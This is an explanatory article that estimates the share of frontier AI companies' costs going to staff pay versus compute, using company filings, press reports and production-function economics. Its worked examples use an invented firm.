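# Researcher Pay as a Share of Frontier AI Costs, and What It Means for Safety and Governance

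## What do frontier AI companies pay for, and what does a labor share measure?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They spend most of their money on computing power and staff. The labor share is staff compensation divided by total costs, and it means little without a definition of which costs the total includes. Depending on that definition, the same company's labor share in the same year can be a third or less than a tenth.

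People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours (one specialized chip running for an hour) or money. Spending on it is growing fast. *The finances of AI*, a running data collection from the industry research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

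### How a company makes a model, and what each stage costs

An AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. The developer adjusts these numbers by repeatedly running the program on data and correcting it. Researchers propose changes to the network's design, the data or the training method, while engineers write the code and keep thousands of chips working together. They receive salaries and benefits, but much of their pay is stock-based compensation, meaning shares or share-like rights. The company records the value of this compensation as an expense, although it pays no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller percentage of the company.

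Including stock pay in a cost total makes a real difference to the labor share. Anthropic's stock-based compensation in the first half of 2026 was $1.9 billion higher than a year earlier, while its cash pay was only $510 million higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Companies also often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out stock pay. For the third quarter of 2026, the investor-research site Sacra gives Anthropic an adjusted operating margin of 15% and an unadjusted one of minus 3%; the adjustment removes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. A labor share calculated from the adjusted costs would miss a large part of what the company spends on labor.

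The staff's first large use of compute is experiments. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers test ideas at several sizes before committing to the expensive version. Some of these tests, called "derisking runs", are rehearsals for a particular large run. Developers also use existing models to produce synthetic data, such as text or worked solutions, for training new models, and they train some models that they never release.

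After all this comes the final training run, the single large computation that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert its size into dollars with a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilization between 15% and 35% in the main phase of training, and for prices between $1.50 and $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so a published "training cost" is usually a rough figure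 even when the number of operations is well known.

The final training run takes up only a small part of R&D compute, which is all the computing used to develop models rather than serve customers. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For slightly later periods, they estimate 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

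The OpenAI estimate rests on the weakest data. Epoch AI based the company's $5 billion total on press accounts of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. It also guessed that OpenAI had spread $1 billion of research compute over two years; one or three years would change the final runs' share to about 12% or 8%. MiniMax's higher figure drops to about 12% without its video models. All three figures measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share would be somewhat larger if measured in operations performed. None of these changes would bring that share close to a majority.

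The final training run can shrink even as total development costs rise. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but its R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also uses compute. Developers do some inference for their own purposes, such as generating synthetic data, and that part belongs to R&D compute. In company accounts, "inference" normally means serving customers. OpenAI paid about $1.8 billion for this in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so part of the cost of serving a model can appear in another company's accounts. By contrast, Sacra points out that the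 compute and infrastructure line in Anthropic's filing includes more than serving customers. Outsiders cannot easily separate the customer portion from the rest.

Most of the rest goes to data licenses, offices, lawyers, marketing and, at some companies, commissions for cloud providers that resell the models. Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, then books the providers' portion as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company that recorded only its own portion as revenue would show lower expenses, and so a higher labor share, for the same business.

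### One payroll, four labor shares

An invented company makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Larkfield has 1,000 research staff, who cost $600,000 each, and 2,000 other employees, who cost $200,000 each. It rents all its chips. Its costs for the year are:

| Cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Pay of research staff | 600 |
| Pay of other staff | 400 |
| R&D compute | 3,000 |
| Inference for customers | 2,400 |
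| Other R&D expense (data licenses, software, laboratory space) | 400 |
| Other operating expense (marketing, commissions, legal) | 1,200 |
| **All operating expense** | **8,000** |

During the year Larkfield releases one model. Half of the research staff's time goes into it, worth $300 million. Its final training run costs $300 million, and the experiments and evaluations that belong to it cost another $300 million. The research staff's labor share now depends on the total:

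| Total | Size ($ million) | Research pay inside it ($ million) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's development cost | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| R&D compute plus research staff | 3,600 | 600 | 17% |
| All R&D expense | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |
| All operating expense | 8,000 | 600 | 7.5% |

The 33% comes from counting the costs of a single project. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It adds up the pay of the researchers, engineers and managers on each project. For compute, it multiplies the final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Larkfield's factor is 2. The share is high because the count includes half of Larkfield's research staff but only a fifth of its R&D compute. It leaves out the other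 four-fifths, which went to general research, synthetic data and models that never shipped, because that compute doesn't belong to any single project.

This may not be the right place to draw the line. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take only a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute. Total R&D compute would then be four to ten times that of the final runs, which is at or above the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The later figures are higher partly because they include research with no tie to a released model, and perhaps also because companies have changed how they work since 2023. Either way, we can infer little about a company's whole research budget from the labor share for one model.

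R&D compute plus research staff is the right total for studying how people and chips together produce research, because it contains only those two inputs. Total R&D expense adds data licenses and other purchases, and comes closest to a category accountants already use. Total operating expense also includes the cost of serving customers, so research staff's share of it can change when research does not. Suppose demand for Larkfield's model doubles and inference costs rise to $4,800 million. Research staff's share of operating expense falls from 7.5% to 5.8%, even though their pay and their work are unchanged.

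In some filings, "operating expense" covers only selling, administration and R&D, and the cost of serving customers is on a separate line. Epoch AI adds the two together when it compares companies' spending, and Larkfield's $8,000 million also includes both. Operating expense excludes financing costs and paper losses, which can be large. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes; its operating loss was $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Inferring the company's costs from its net loss would make the total nearly six times too large and the labor share nearly six times too small.

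Even once the total is settled, labor's share depends on whether the analyst counts stock and how they price compute. If half of the research pay at Larkfield is stock and the analyst counts only cash, labor's share of the single model's cost drops from 33% to 20%, and its share of R&D compute plus research staff drops from 17% to 9%. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing chip-hours at public rental rates gave figures about twice as high, on average, as counting the wear on chips the developer owns. Doubling the compute bill for Larkfield's model would also reduce its labor share to 20%. The full purchase price of the chips is much higher than the cost of using them for one run. They estimate that the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, while the final run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy.

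### Researchers and everyone else

So far the numerator has been the pay of research staff, but most published figures use the pay of all employees. At Larkfield that is $1,000 million, or 12.5% of operating expense instead of 7.5%. Neither this total nor the average per employee shows how much researchers cost. Larkfield spends about $333,000 per employee, little more than half of what it spends per researcher.

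Real figures have the same limit. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026 works out at $106,920 per employee per month. This is an average over the whole workforce of about 5,300, including salespeople and lawyers. Researchers may well earn more than that, but we can't work out how much more from this figure.

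Accounting rules are much of the reason companies disclose so little about researcher pay. Companies usually group expenses by function (R&D, sales, administration) or by kind (pay, rent, depreciation), and no standard requires them to break down pay by occupation. Until recently, US standards did not generally require them to show pay within each function either, according to BDO's *FASB Finalizes ASU to Disaggregate Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets those standards, now requires public companies to disclose the employee compensation in each main expense line, including R&D. The rule applies to fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, so the first full-year figures will cover 2027.

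The rule requiring companies to break down expense lines by type will be of limited help in measuring researcher pay. An R&D line covers product engineers and support staff as well as the people who work on frontier models, and at Google or Meta it also covers thousands of people who work on something else entirely. The rule does not separate pay by role, so it may reveal nothing new about research at a company that already reports all its personnel costs as a single line. It also does not apply to companies that stay private. Few developers have much reason to disclose researcher pay voluntarily, since the figure would probably be useful to anyone trying to hire their staff.

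Without disclosure, outsiders have to estimate staff costs. Cottier and colleagues started with the contributor lists that developers publish with their models: 25 names for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. The lists don't show how many hours each person worked, so for most models they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full time on the project, with a median of 20%. For Gemini Ultra they assumed about 1% for each of the 428 people in the lowest category, and still thought their estimate of the staff cost might be too high. They took pay from salary-comparison websites, which gave a median of $330,000 a year including stock and benefits. That was a reasonable baseline in 2024, but it looks low next to 2026 pay packages.

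### What depends on the share

The answers to four questions in AI policy and forecasting depend on how large the labor share is and which of these shares is used. The first is whether governments can still steer AI development through rules on chips and compute if a good part of the research budget goes to people. The second is whether companies' dependence on a small, expensive group of researchers lets immigration policy, professional norms or staff pressure influence what gets built. The third is whether high research salaries give companies a strong motive to automate research with AI. The fourth is how much a forecast of AI speeding up AI research should depend on the supply of researchers, human or artificial, relative to the supply of chips.

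## How large is the labor share in the published accounts?

In the company accounts that became public in 2026, staff costs make up roughly 15% to 30% of combined spending on people and compute. Older estimates for single models run from 29% to 49%, but part of that gap comes from how analysts price chips. OpenAI has not published its current payroll, and its leaked accounts give only lower and upper bounds.

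### Estimates for single models

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff and compute costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They based the staff costs on public contributor lists, but pay and the length of each project, from first experiments to publication, were not public. They drew those values repeatedly from ranges they thought plausible and took the median result. Base salaries hardly varied in these draws ($140,000 to $160,000 a year), but stock ranged from $35,000 to $490,000, so most of the uncertainty about pay comes from stock.

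The chip cost is the value the chips lost during the project, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips do more work for the same money.

With this method, staff make up 29% to 49% of a model's development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Excluding stock compensation lowers the staff share to between 19% and 33%, although the paper's results section has 21% as the low end. The staff share was about the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, even though the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff costs must also have grown about twentyfold. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying the share to later models because they had so little data.

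The 49% labor share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues think it is unusually high. Google trained the model on chips it designed and has never sold, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues instead used the midpoint between a rough manufacturing cost and the market price of comparable chips. Google gets its chips more cheaply than a company that has to buy them, which lowers the hardware cost and raises the labor share. The model's very long contributor list may also have inflated the staff cost.

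The weakest input is the fraction of full time that people worked. The assumed range of 5% to 80% makes GPT-4's contributors equivalent to between 14 and 227 full-time people, who would together earn about $5 million to $75 million a year at median pay.

The labor share also depends heavily on how the chips are priced. If compute for these four models cost twice as much at public rental prices, in line with the average, staff would make up only 17% to 32% of the total, close to the range in recent company accounts. Part of the steep fall from 49% for Gemini Ultra to a figure of 15% for a company that rents its chips would therefore come from a change in how the analyst priced the chips.

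### Accounts of whole companies

The clearest comparison of spending on staff and R&D compute comes from Epoch AI's figures for two fairly small companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, taken from their listing documents. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the combined total. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of the year, so its staff share was 28%.

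Both staff figures cover all employees, so the share for researchers alone is lower. It is also unclear how well the figures apply to larger companies. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft more than 50 times as much for R&D as MiniMax spent on R&D compute, with MiniMax's nine-month figure scaled up to a full year. The two Chinese companies also differ when all operating expenses are counted. Staff made up 23% of the total at Z.ai and 15% at MiniMax, which spent more on serving customers ($38 million against $9 million) and had larger miscellaneous costs.

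For OpenAI, the best evidence is a set of audited accounts leaked to the technology writer Ed Zitron. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) reports that the company's R&D expense for 2025 was $19.18 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks it most likely paid for training models. The remaining $8.59 billion, or 45%, covers research staff as well as data, software and any computing that OpenAI rented from other suppliers. Research staff therefore account for less than 45% of R&D expense, and possibly far less.

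A similar subtraction for 2024 gives a lower ceiling. OpenAI's R&D expense that year was $7.81 billion, and Denain and Wu put its R&D compute at $5 billion, which leaves 36% for everything else. The rise from 36% to 45% does not show that pay grew, because the 2024 figure removes an estimate of all R&D compute, while the 2025 figure removes only one supplier's bill. The earlier projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 was probably too low, since the leaked accounts show that the company paid Microsoft alone more than that for R&D.

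Stock pay gives a lower bound on the labor share. 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, relays a report by The Information on documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's stock-based compensation was more than $2.3 billion. Its revenue of $5.7 billion and operating loss of $9.3 billion imply total costs of $15 billion, so stock pay alone was at least 15% of costs. Salaries and benefits would add to that. Staff pay must also have been more than 15% of combined spending on staff and compute, since that combined spending can't exceed total costs.

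The published extracts from the 2025 accounts have no figure for stock pay. According to 龙, stock pay in the first quarter of 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier, so the figure for the first quarter of 2025 was below about $1.2 billion. If stock pay rose evenly between those quarters, it would have come to about $6 billion for 2025, or a little under a fifth of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs. This is only an interpolation, and stock expense often varies sharply from quarter to quarter.

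Anthropic's payroll and compute costs are both public, most recently in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 ahead of its stock-market listing. The third-quarter statements in it are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Employee compensation for the quarter was about $1.7 billion, from which Kabir calculated an average of about $107,000 per employee per month. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, according to Sacra's regularly updated company profile, *Anthropic*. Employee compensation was therefore about 15% of the combined total.

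The labor share was much higher in the first half of the year than in the third quarter. EconoTimes reports first-half expenses of $3.152 billion for personnel and $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, so personnel made up 26% of the two combined. Labor's share of all operating expenses fell from 19% in the first half to 10% in the third quarter.

Stock was the largest part of the third-quarter payroll. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item that relays Business Insider's reading of the filing, puts it at $1.1 billion. The company's profit figures support this. An adjusted margin of 15% on revenue of $16.956 billion is a profit of about $2.5 billion, while the unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. Of the $3.1 billion difference, $2 billion is a charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which leaves $1.1 billion for stock pay. Per employee, stock comes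 to about $69,000 a month and the rest of the payroll to about $38,000. The true averages are probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic was hiring quickly and these figures divide the whole quarter's pay by the headcount at its end.

Anthropic's 15% counts the pay of non-research staff as labor, and the total it is measured against includes compute that serves customers. Removing that compute would raise the labor share, and removing non-research staff would lower it. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports that put R&D at $4.1 billion of a $6.8 billion compute bill, or 60%. If that proportion still held in the third quarter of 2026, pay for all staff would be 22% of spending on staff and R&D compute. If researchers received half of that pay, their share would be about 13% after excluding other staff. Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that the two corrections may roughly cancel.

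The press reports that Epoch AI used are less helpful for Anthropic's payroll. Subtracting compute from a projected total of $9.7 billion for 2025 leaves $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. If all of that were pay, staff would account for 41% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute. The filing suggests a smaller payroll. EconoTimes reports that personnel expenses grew 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which implies that they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. If they grew steadily, they would have been about $1.3 billion in the second half of 2025 and $1.8 billion for the year.

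The same press reports were more accurate on compute, which they put at $6.8 billion for 2025. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute in the first nine months of that year, according to Sacra. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives fourth-quarter revenue as roughly 0.7 times the cost of compute, which implies compute spending of about $2.9 billion that quarter and about $7.3 billion for the year. A payroll of $1.8 billion would then have been about 20% of combined spending on staff and compute.

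The table puts these figures together. Staff costs include stock except where it says otherwise.

| Company or models | Whose pay | Denominator | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra | Project researchers, engineers and managers | One model's development cost | 29–49% |
| The same four models, without stock | Project researchers, engineers and managers | One model's development cost | 19–33% |
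| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | All staff | Staff plus R&D compute | 25% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | All staff | All operating expense | 15% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | All staff | Staff plus R&D compute | 28% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | All staff | All operating expense | 23% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research staff | All R&D expense | Below 45% |
| OpenAI, January–March 2026 | All staff | All operating expense | Above 15% |
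| Anthropic, 2025 | All staff (interpolated) | Staff plus all compute | About 20% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | All staff | Staff plus all compute | 26% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | All staff | All operating expense | 19% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | All staff | Staff plus all compute | 15% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | All staff | All operating expense | 10% |

### How stock distorts the figures

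The largest distortion comes from the rules for recording stock pay. Under US rules, a company records a share grant at its value on the day of the grant, spreads that expense over the years the employee has to stay, and doesn't adjust it when the share price changes. Suppose an engineer joins with $400,000 of shares over four years. The accounts show $100,000 a year, even if the share price rises tenfold and the engineer receives shares worth $1 million a year.

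Anthropic's investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. The price per share rose by less than that because the company issued new shares, but many of the shares that employees received in 2026 must have been worth several times their recorded cost. If the shares recorded at $1.1 billion in the third quarter were worth twice that amount, staff would have accounted for 22% of the combined cost of people and compute instead of 15%, and if they were worth four times as much, 34%.

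The recorded expense can be far smaller than the value of employees' equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values the shares tied to employees' options and share units at the listing price of $83, which comes to $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee. Anthropic recorded total personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the equity figure covers several years of grants, includes shares that employees have yet to earn, and ignores what option holders must pay to buy theirs. The equity is also very unevenly spread. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early hires are due to be worth $100 million or more.

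The right value depends on the question. The grant-date value is closer to what the company agreed to pay when it hired someone. The current value is closer to what shareholders now give up to keep that person, and to what a rival would have to offer. Recorded costs also lag behind the share price, since each new hire's grant enters the accounts at the new price. A company's reported stock expense can therefore keep growing for years after its share price stops rising.

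The conditions on a stock grant can move its expense from one year to another. Private companies often award share units that employees receive only if the company goes public or is acquired. The company generally records no expense for these units until that happens, and then records the expense for all the work already done to earn them in a single quarter. The accounts therefore understate the labor share before the event and greatly overstate it in that quarter.

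Anthropic recorded stock expense well before its listing, so at least some of its awards have no listing condition. But it had about 1.03 billion share units outstanding. If only a tenth of them had a listing condition, those units were worth $20 each when granted, and employees had already done the required work, the charge would be about $2 billion, more than the whole third-quarter payroll.

Employee share sales can have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares. When investors in such a sale pay more than the shares' assessed value, the company may have to record the excess as pay. Such a charge would help explain why Anthropic's payroll was already so high in the first half of the year.

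The donation program is harder to classify. Anthropic gives to charity alongside its employees, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting $2 billion as a non-cash charge. The $1.7 billion payroll excludes this charge, which seems reasonable because the money goes to charities, but a company might offer such a program partly to attract staff. Counting the charge as pay would raise the third-quarter labor share from 15% to 27%.

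### Labor that appears elsewhere, and compute at unusual prices

Companies sometimes acquire a startup mainly for its team. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, buys a startup for $200 million to get its 20 researchers. It pays the owners $150 million outright, and the other $50 million depends on the researchers staying for two years. Only the $50 million counts as pay, at $25 million a year. The $150 million normally goes onto the balance sheet as the value of the acquired business.

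If Larkfield had hired the same people directly and promised them $200 million over two years, its research payroll would have risen by $100 million a year. Research staff would then account for 19% of combined spending on R&D compute and research staff. With the acquisition, the share stays at 17%. A company that does much of its hiring through acquisitions will seem to spend less on researchers than it does.

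Using contractors also lowers the recorded share. AI developers pay outside firms for people who write training examples, grade model outputs or test for dangerous behavior. Economists would count this work as labor, but the accounts record it as a purchased service. If half of Larkfield's $400 million in other R&D expense paid for such work, counting it as labor would raise the share from 17% to 21%. The staff estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra also omit these workers, because they cover only people on the contributor lists.

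A developer's compute suppliers are often also its investors. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and is one of its largest compute suppliers. A cloud company can make part of its investment in computing credits, or offer a discount as part of a wider deal. If the developer records credits at list price, its compute bill looks larger than it would in an ordinary purchase, and its labor share looks smaller. A discount has the opposite effect. Outsiders can't easily tell how large these effects are. A 20% error in Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, in either direction, would move its labor share by two or three percentage points.

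The price of compute also depends on how far ahead a company buys it. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation in the filing that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The explanation does not include the size of the premium. If the short-term price was double the long-term one, the same compute would have cost $2.5 billion less under long contracts, and the labor share would have been 19%. So expensive short-term compute accounts for some of the drop from 26%, though probably less than half.

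### Is the share falling?

Anthropic's recorded labor share fell quickly during 2026. Tully puts its compute cost in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Compute cost then jumped to almost $10 billion in the third. Stock pay hardly changed. The difference between the company's adjusted and unadjusted results, which is mostly stock pay, was about $1.1 billion in the first quarter, $1.2 billion in the second and $1.1 billion in the third. If total payroll was just as steady in the first half, the labor share was about 32% in the first quarter, 22% in the second and 15% in the third.

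Even without stock, the labor share fell from between 9% and 12% of the cost of people and compute in the first half to about 6% in the third quarter. The first-half figure depends on how much of the adjustment was stock. Halving the price of the short-term compute would raise the third-quarter share only to 7.5%. But valuing stock at current prices could eliminate the fall in the total labor share, because the company's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026.

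Anthropic's labor share has not declined steadily over a longer period. It seems to have gone from about 20% in 2025 to 26% and then to 15%. Compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, while personnel expense in the first half was 5.9 times that of a year earlier, so payroll may well have grown faster than compute until the middle of 2026. A single quarter with an unusual amount of short-term compute is weak evidence for a trend. The other companies' accounts don't help establish one, because there is only one labor share for each of the Chinese companies and none for OpenAI.

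Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its cash payroll during 2026, and its contracts suggest that this will continue. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Some of this may pay for equipment that Anthropic will expense over several years. If it expensed the full amount in those 12 months, annual payroll would have to rise from about $6.8 billion, at the third-quarter rate, to about $12 billion to keep the labor share at 15%. Stock charges from the listing could supply much of that increase, so the first accounts after it may show a higher labor share even if cash payroll is still growing more slowly than the compute bill.

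## What does a cost share reveal about an input's importance?

If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, an input's share of costs equals its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. So if research staff account for 17% of what an AI company spends on researchers and R&D compute, 1% more staff should produce about 0.17% more research. Cost shares are useful because outsiders can sometimes see a company's costs but can rarely measure its research output. But the equality depends on several assumptions that fit AI companies badly, and it only describes small changes.

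### From shares to elasticities

Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, spends $600 million on 1,000 researchers and $3 billion on R&D compute. Suppose it wants to do its research at the lowest cost, and can hire people and rent chips in any quantity at the going price. The last million dollars it spends on staff must add as much research as the last million it spends on compute. If staff added more, Larkfield could move money from chips to people and get more research for the same total. Each further researcher would add a little less, because there would be fewer chips per person, and eventually moving more money would no longer help.

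At that point, 1% more staff costs $6 million and 1% more compute costs $30 million. An extra million dollars adds the same amount of research whether it is spent on staff or compute, so the extra compute adds five times as much as the extra staff. If returns to scale are constant, meaning that 1% more of both inputs gives 1% more research, the two elasticities must add up to 1. They are therefore 1/6 for staff and 5/6 for compute, the same as the cost shares.

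In symbols, let w be pay per researcher, L the number of researchers, R the amount of research and c the cost of one more unit of research. One more researcher adds w/c units, so

output elasticity of labor = (w/c) × (L/R) = wL ÷ cR

With constant returns, cR is the total cost, and wL divided by total cost is the labor share.

Research may not have constant returns, since a lab with twice as many people and chips may duplicate some work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) allow for this by raising combined research effort to a power of at most 1. If that power were 0.6, Larkfield's elasticities would be 0.10 for staff and 0.50 for compute. Compute's elasticity would still be five times that of staff, but each input's cost share would overstate how much research output would grow if the lab added more of that input.

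Economists who model AI research often rely on this kind of reasoning. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) links compute's share of spending to the production function by assuming a competitive R&D sector. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides its staff and compute to get the most research.

### How far the share can be stretched

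A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The simplest one in common use is the Cobb–Douglas function:

R = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

Here K is the quantity of compute and A is general productivity. *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) shows that one more unit of labor adds a × R/L to output. Multiplying by L/R gives an output elasticity of a, whatever the mix of people and chips. The labor share therefore also always equals a. If pay doubles, the company employs half as many researchers per chip and spends the same fraction of its budget on them.

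That makes Cobb–Douglas a poor tool for studying a labor share that moves. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is more flexible:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when pay goes up 1% relative to the price of compute. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the idea independently in the early 1930s, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, and Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow built the CES function around it in 1961. When σ is zero, the company needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a pay rise increases the labor share because the company can't cut its staff enough to offset it. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the labor share falls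 instead.

The table shows what would happen to Larkfield's research if its staff changed but its compute did not. Labor's share starts at 17% in every column.

| Research staff | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | +0.17% | +0.17% | +0.17% |
| Twice as many | +9% | +12% | +14% |
| Half as many | −14% | −11% | −10% |
| One-tenth as many | −60% | −32% | −21% |
| None | −100% | −100% | −31% |

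The labor share is enough to fill in the first row. Every other row also depends on σ, and a single year's accounts contain no information about σ. Most policy questions about researchers concern changes much larger than 1%.

### A small team without which nothing ships

Suppose ten of Larkfield's engineers keep its chips working together during large training runs. The ten cost $6 million a year, less than 0.2% of spending on research staff and R&D compute. If all ten left, no run would finish and Larkfield would have nothing to release. Hiring an eleventh would make the runs only slightly more reliable.

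Larkfield pays each of these engineers about $600,000, which is what one more or one fewer of them is worth. Their average value is far higher. If the research program is worth the $3,600 million it costs, and all of it depends on the team, the average is $360 million per engineer. No single engineer can demand close to that as long as Larkfield can hire a replacement at the usual rate. The team's tiny cost share accurately measures what an eleventh engineer would add, but it doesn't show how much Larkfield would lose without the team.

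If the ten engineers bargain together and nobody else can do their work, the average value becomes relevant to their pay. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) analyzes a similar case, a strike by plasterers. Builders can't finish a house without plasterers, so the most the builders will offer is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else needed to build it. If Larkfield's program were worth $4,000 million and everything else cost $3,594 million, the limit for the ten engineers would be $406 million. The limit would be about $3,400 million if Larkfield had already committed to pay $3,000 million for compute it couldn't resell, because it would owe that money whether or not the engineers came back.

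Marshall thought substitutes usually limit such demands, because builders can use less plaster or find people outside the trade who do the work tolerably well. Larkfield could run smaller training jobs or retrain other engineers, so the most it would pay is probably well below these figures.

### Where AI companies break the assumptions

Frontier researchers are scarce, and some probably earn much more than they would need to stay in the field. Economists call the excess rent. If a researcher would do the same work for $300,000 but earns $600,000 because companies bid against each other, half of the pay is rent. This alone doesn't bias the labor share, because Larkfield still has to pay $600,000 for each researcher and so hires until the last one adds that much value. Rent does affect whether people would leave if pay fell. If every company cut pay by a third, this researcher would still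 earn $400,000 and would stay.

Rents bias the cost share upward when researchers bargain for more than the value the last one hired adds, as the ten engineers might. If $100 million of Larkfield's research payroll were such rents, labor's output elasticity would be about 14%, below its recorded cost share of 17%.

The largest companies may also employ so many of the available researchers that their own hiring pushes up pay. Suppose Larkfield has to raise pay by 0.25% to attract 1% more researchers. Ten new people cost $6 million in pay plus $1.5 million in raises for existing staff, or $750,000 each. The general formula for the true cost of one more worker is w × (1 + 1/ε) (Angrist 2024, in *Labor Demand*), where w is pay and ε is the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when pay rises 1%. Here ε is 4, so Larkfield stops hiring once another researcher would add less than $750,000.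 Valuing staff at that figure puts labor's elasticity at 20%, which is higher than the recorded share. The gap is smaller if the company can pay newcomers more without raising everyone else's pay.

A company whose purchases move the price of chips has the opposite problem, because its recorded compute costs understate what more compute adds. This effect is probably weaker. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so none of them dominates demand. Nvidia's power as a seller makes chips expensive, but it doesn't cause this understatement, because a buyer who can't influence the price still weighs that price against what the chips add.

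Shortages matter more, because if a developer can't get all the chips it wants at the contract price, the last chip adds more value than it costs, and the labor share overstates labor's importance relative to compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a company whose success depends on access to compute amid intense competition.

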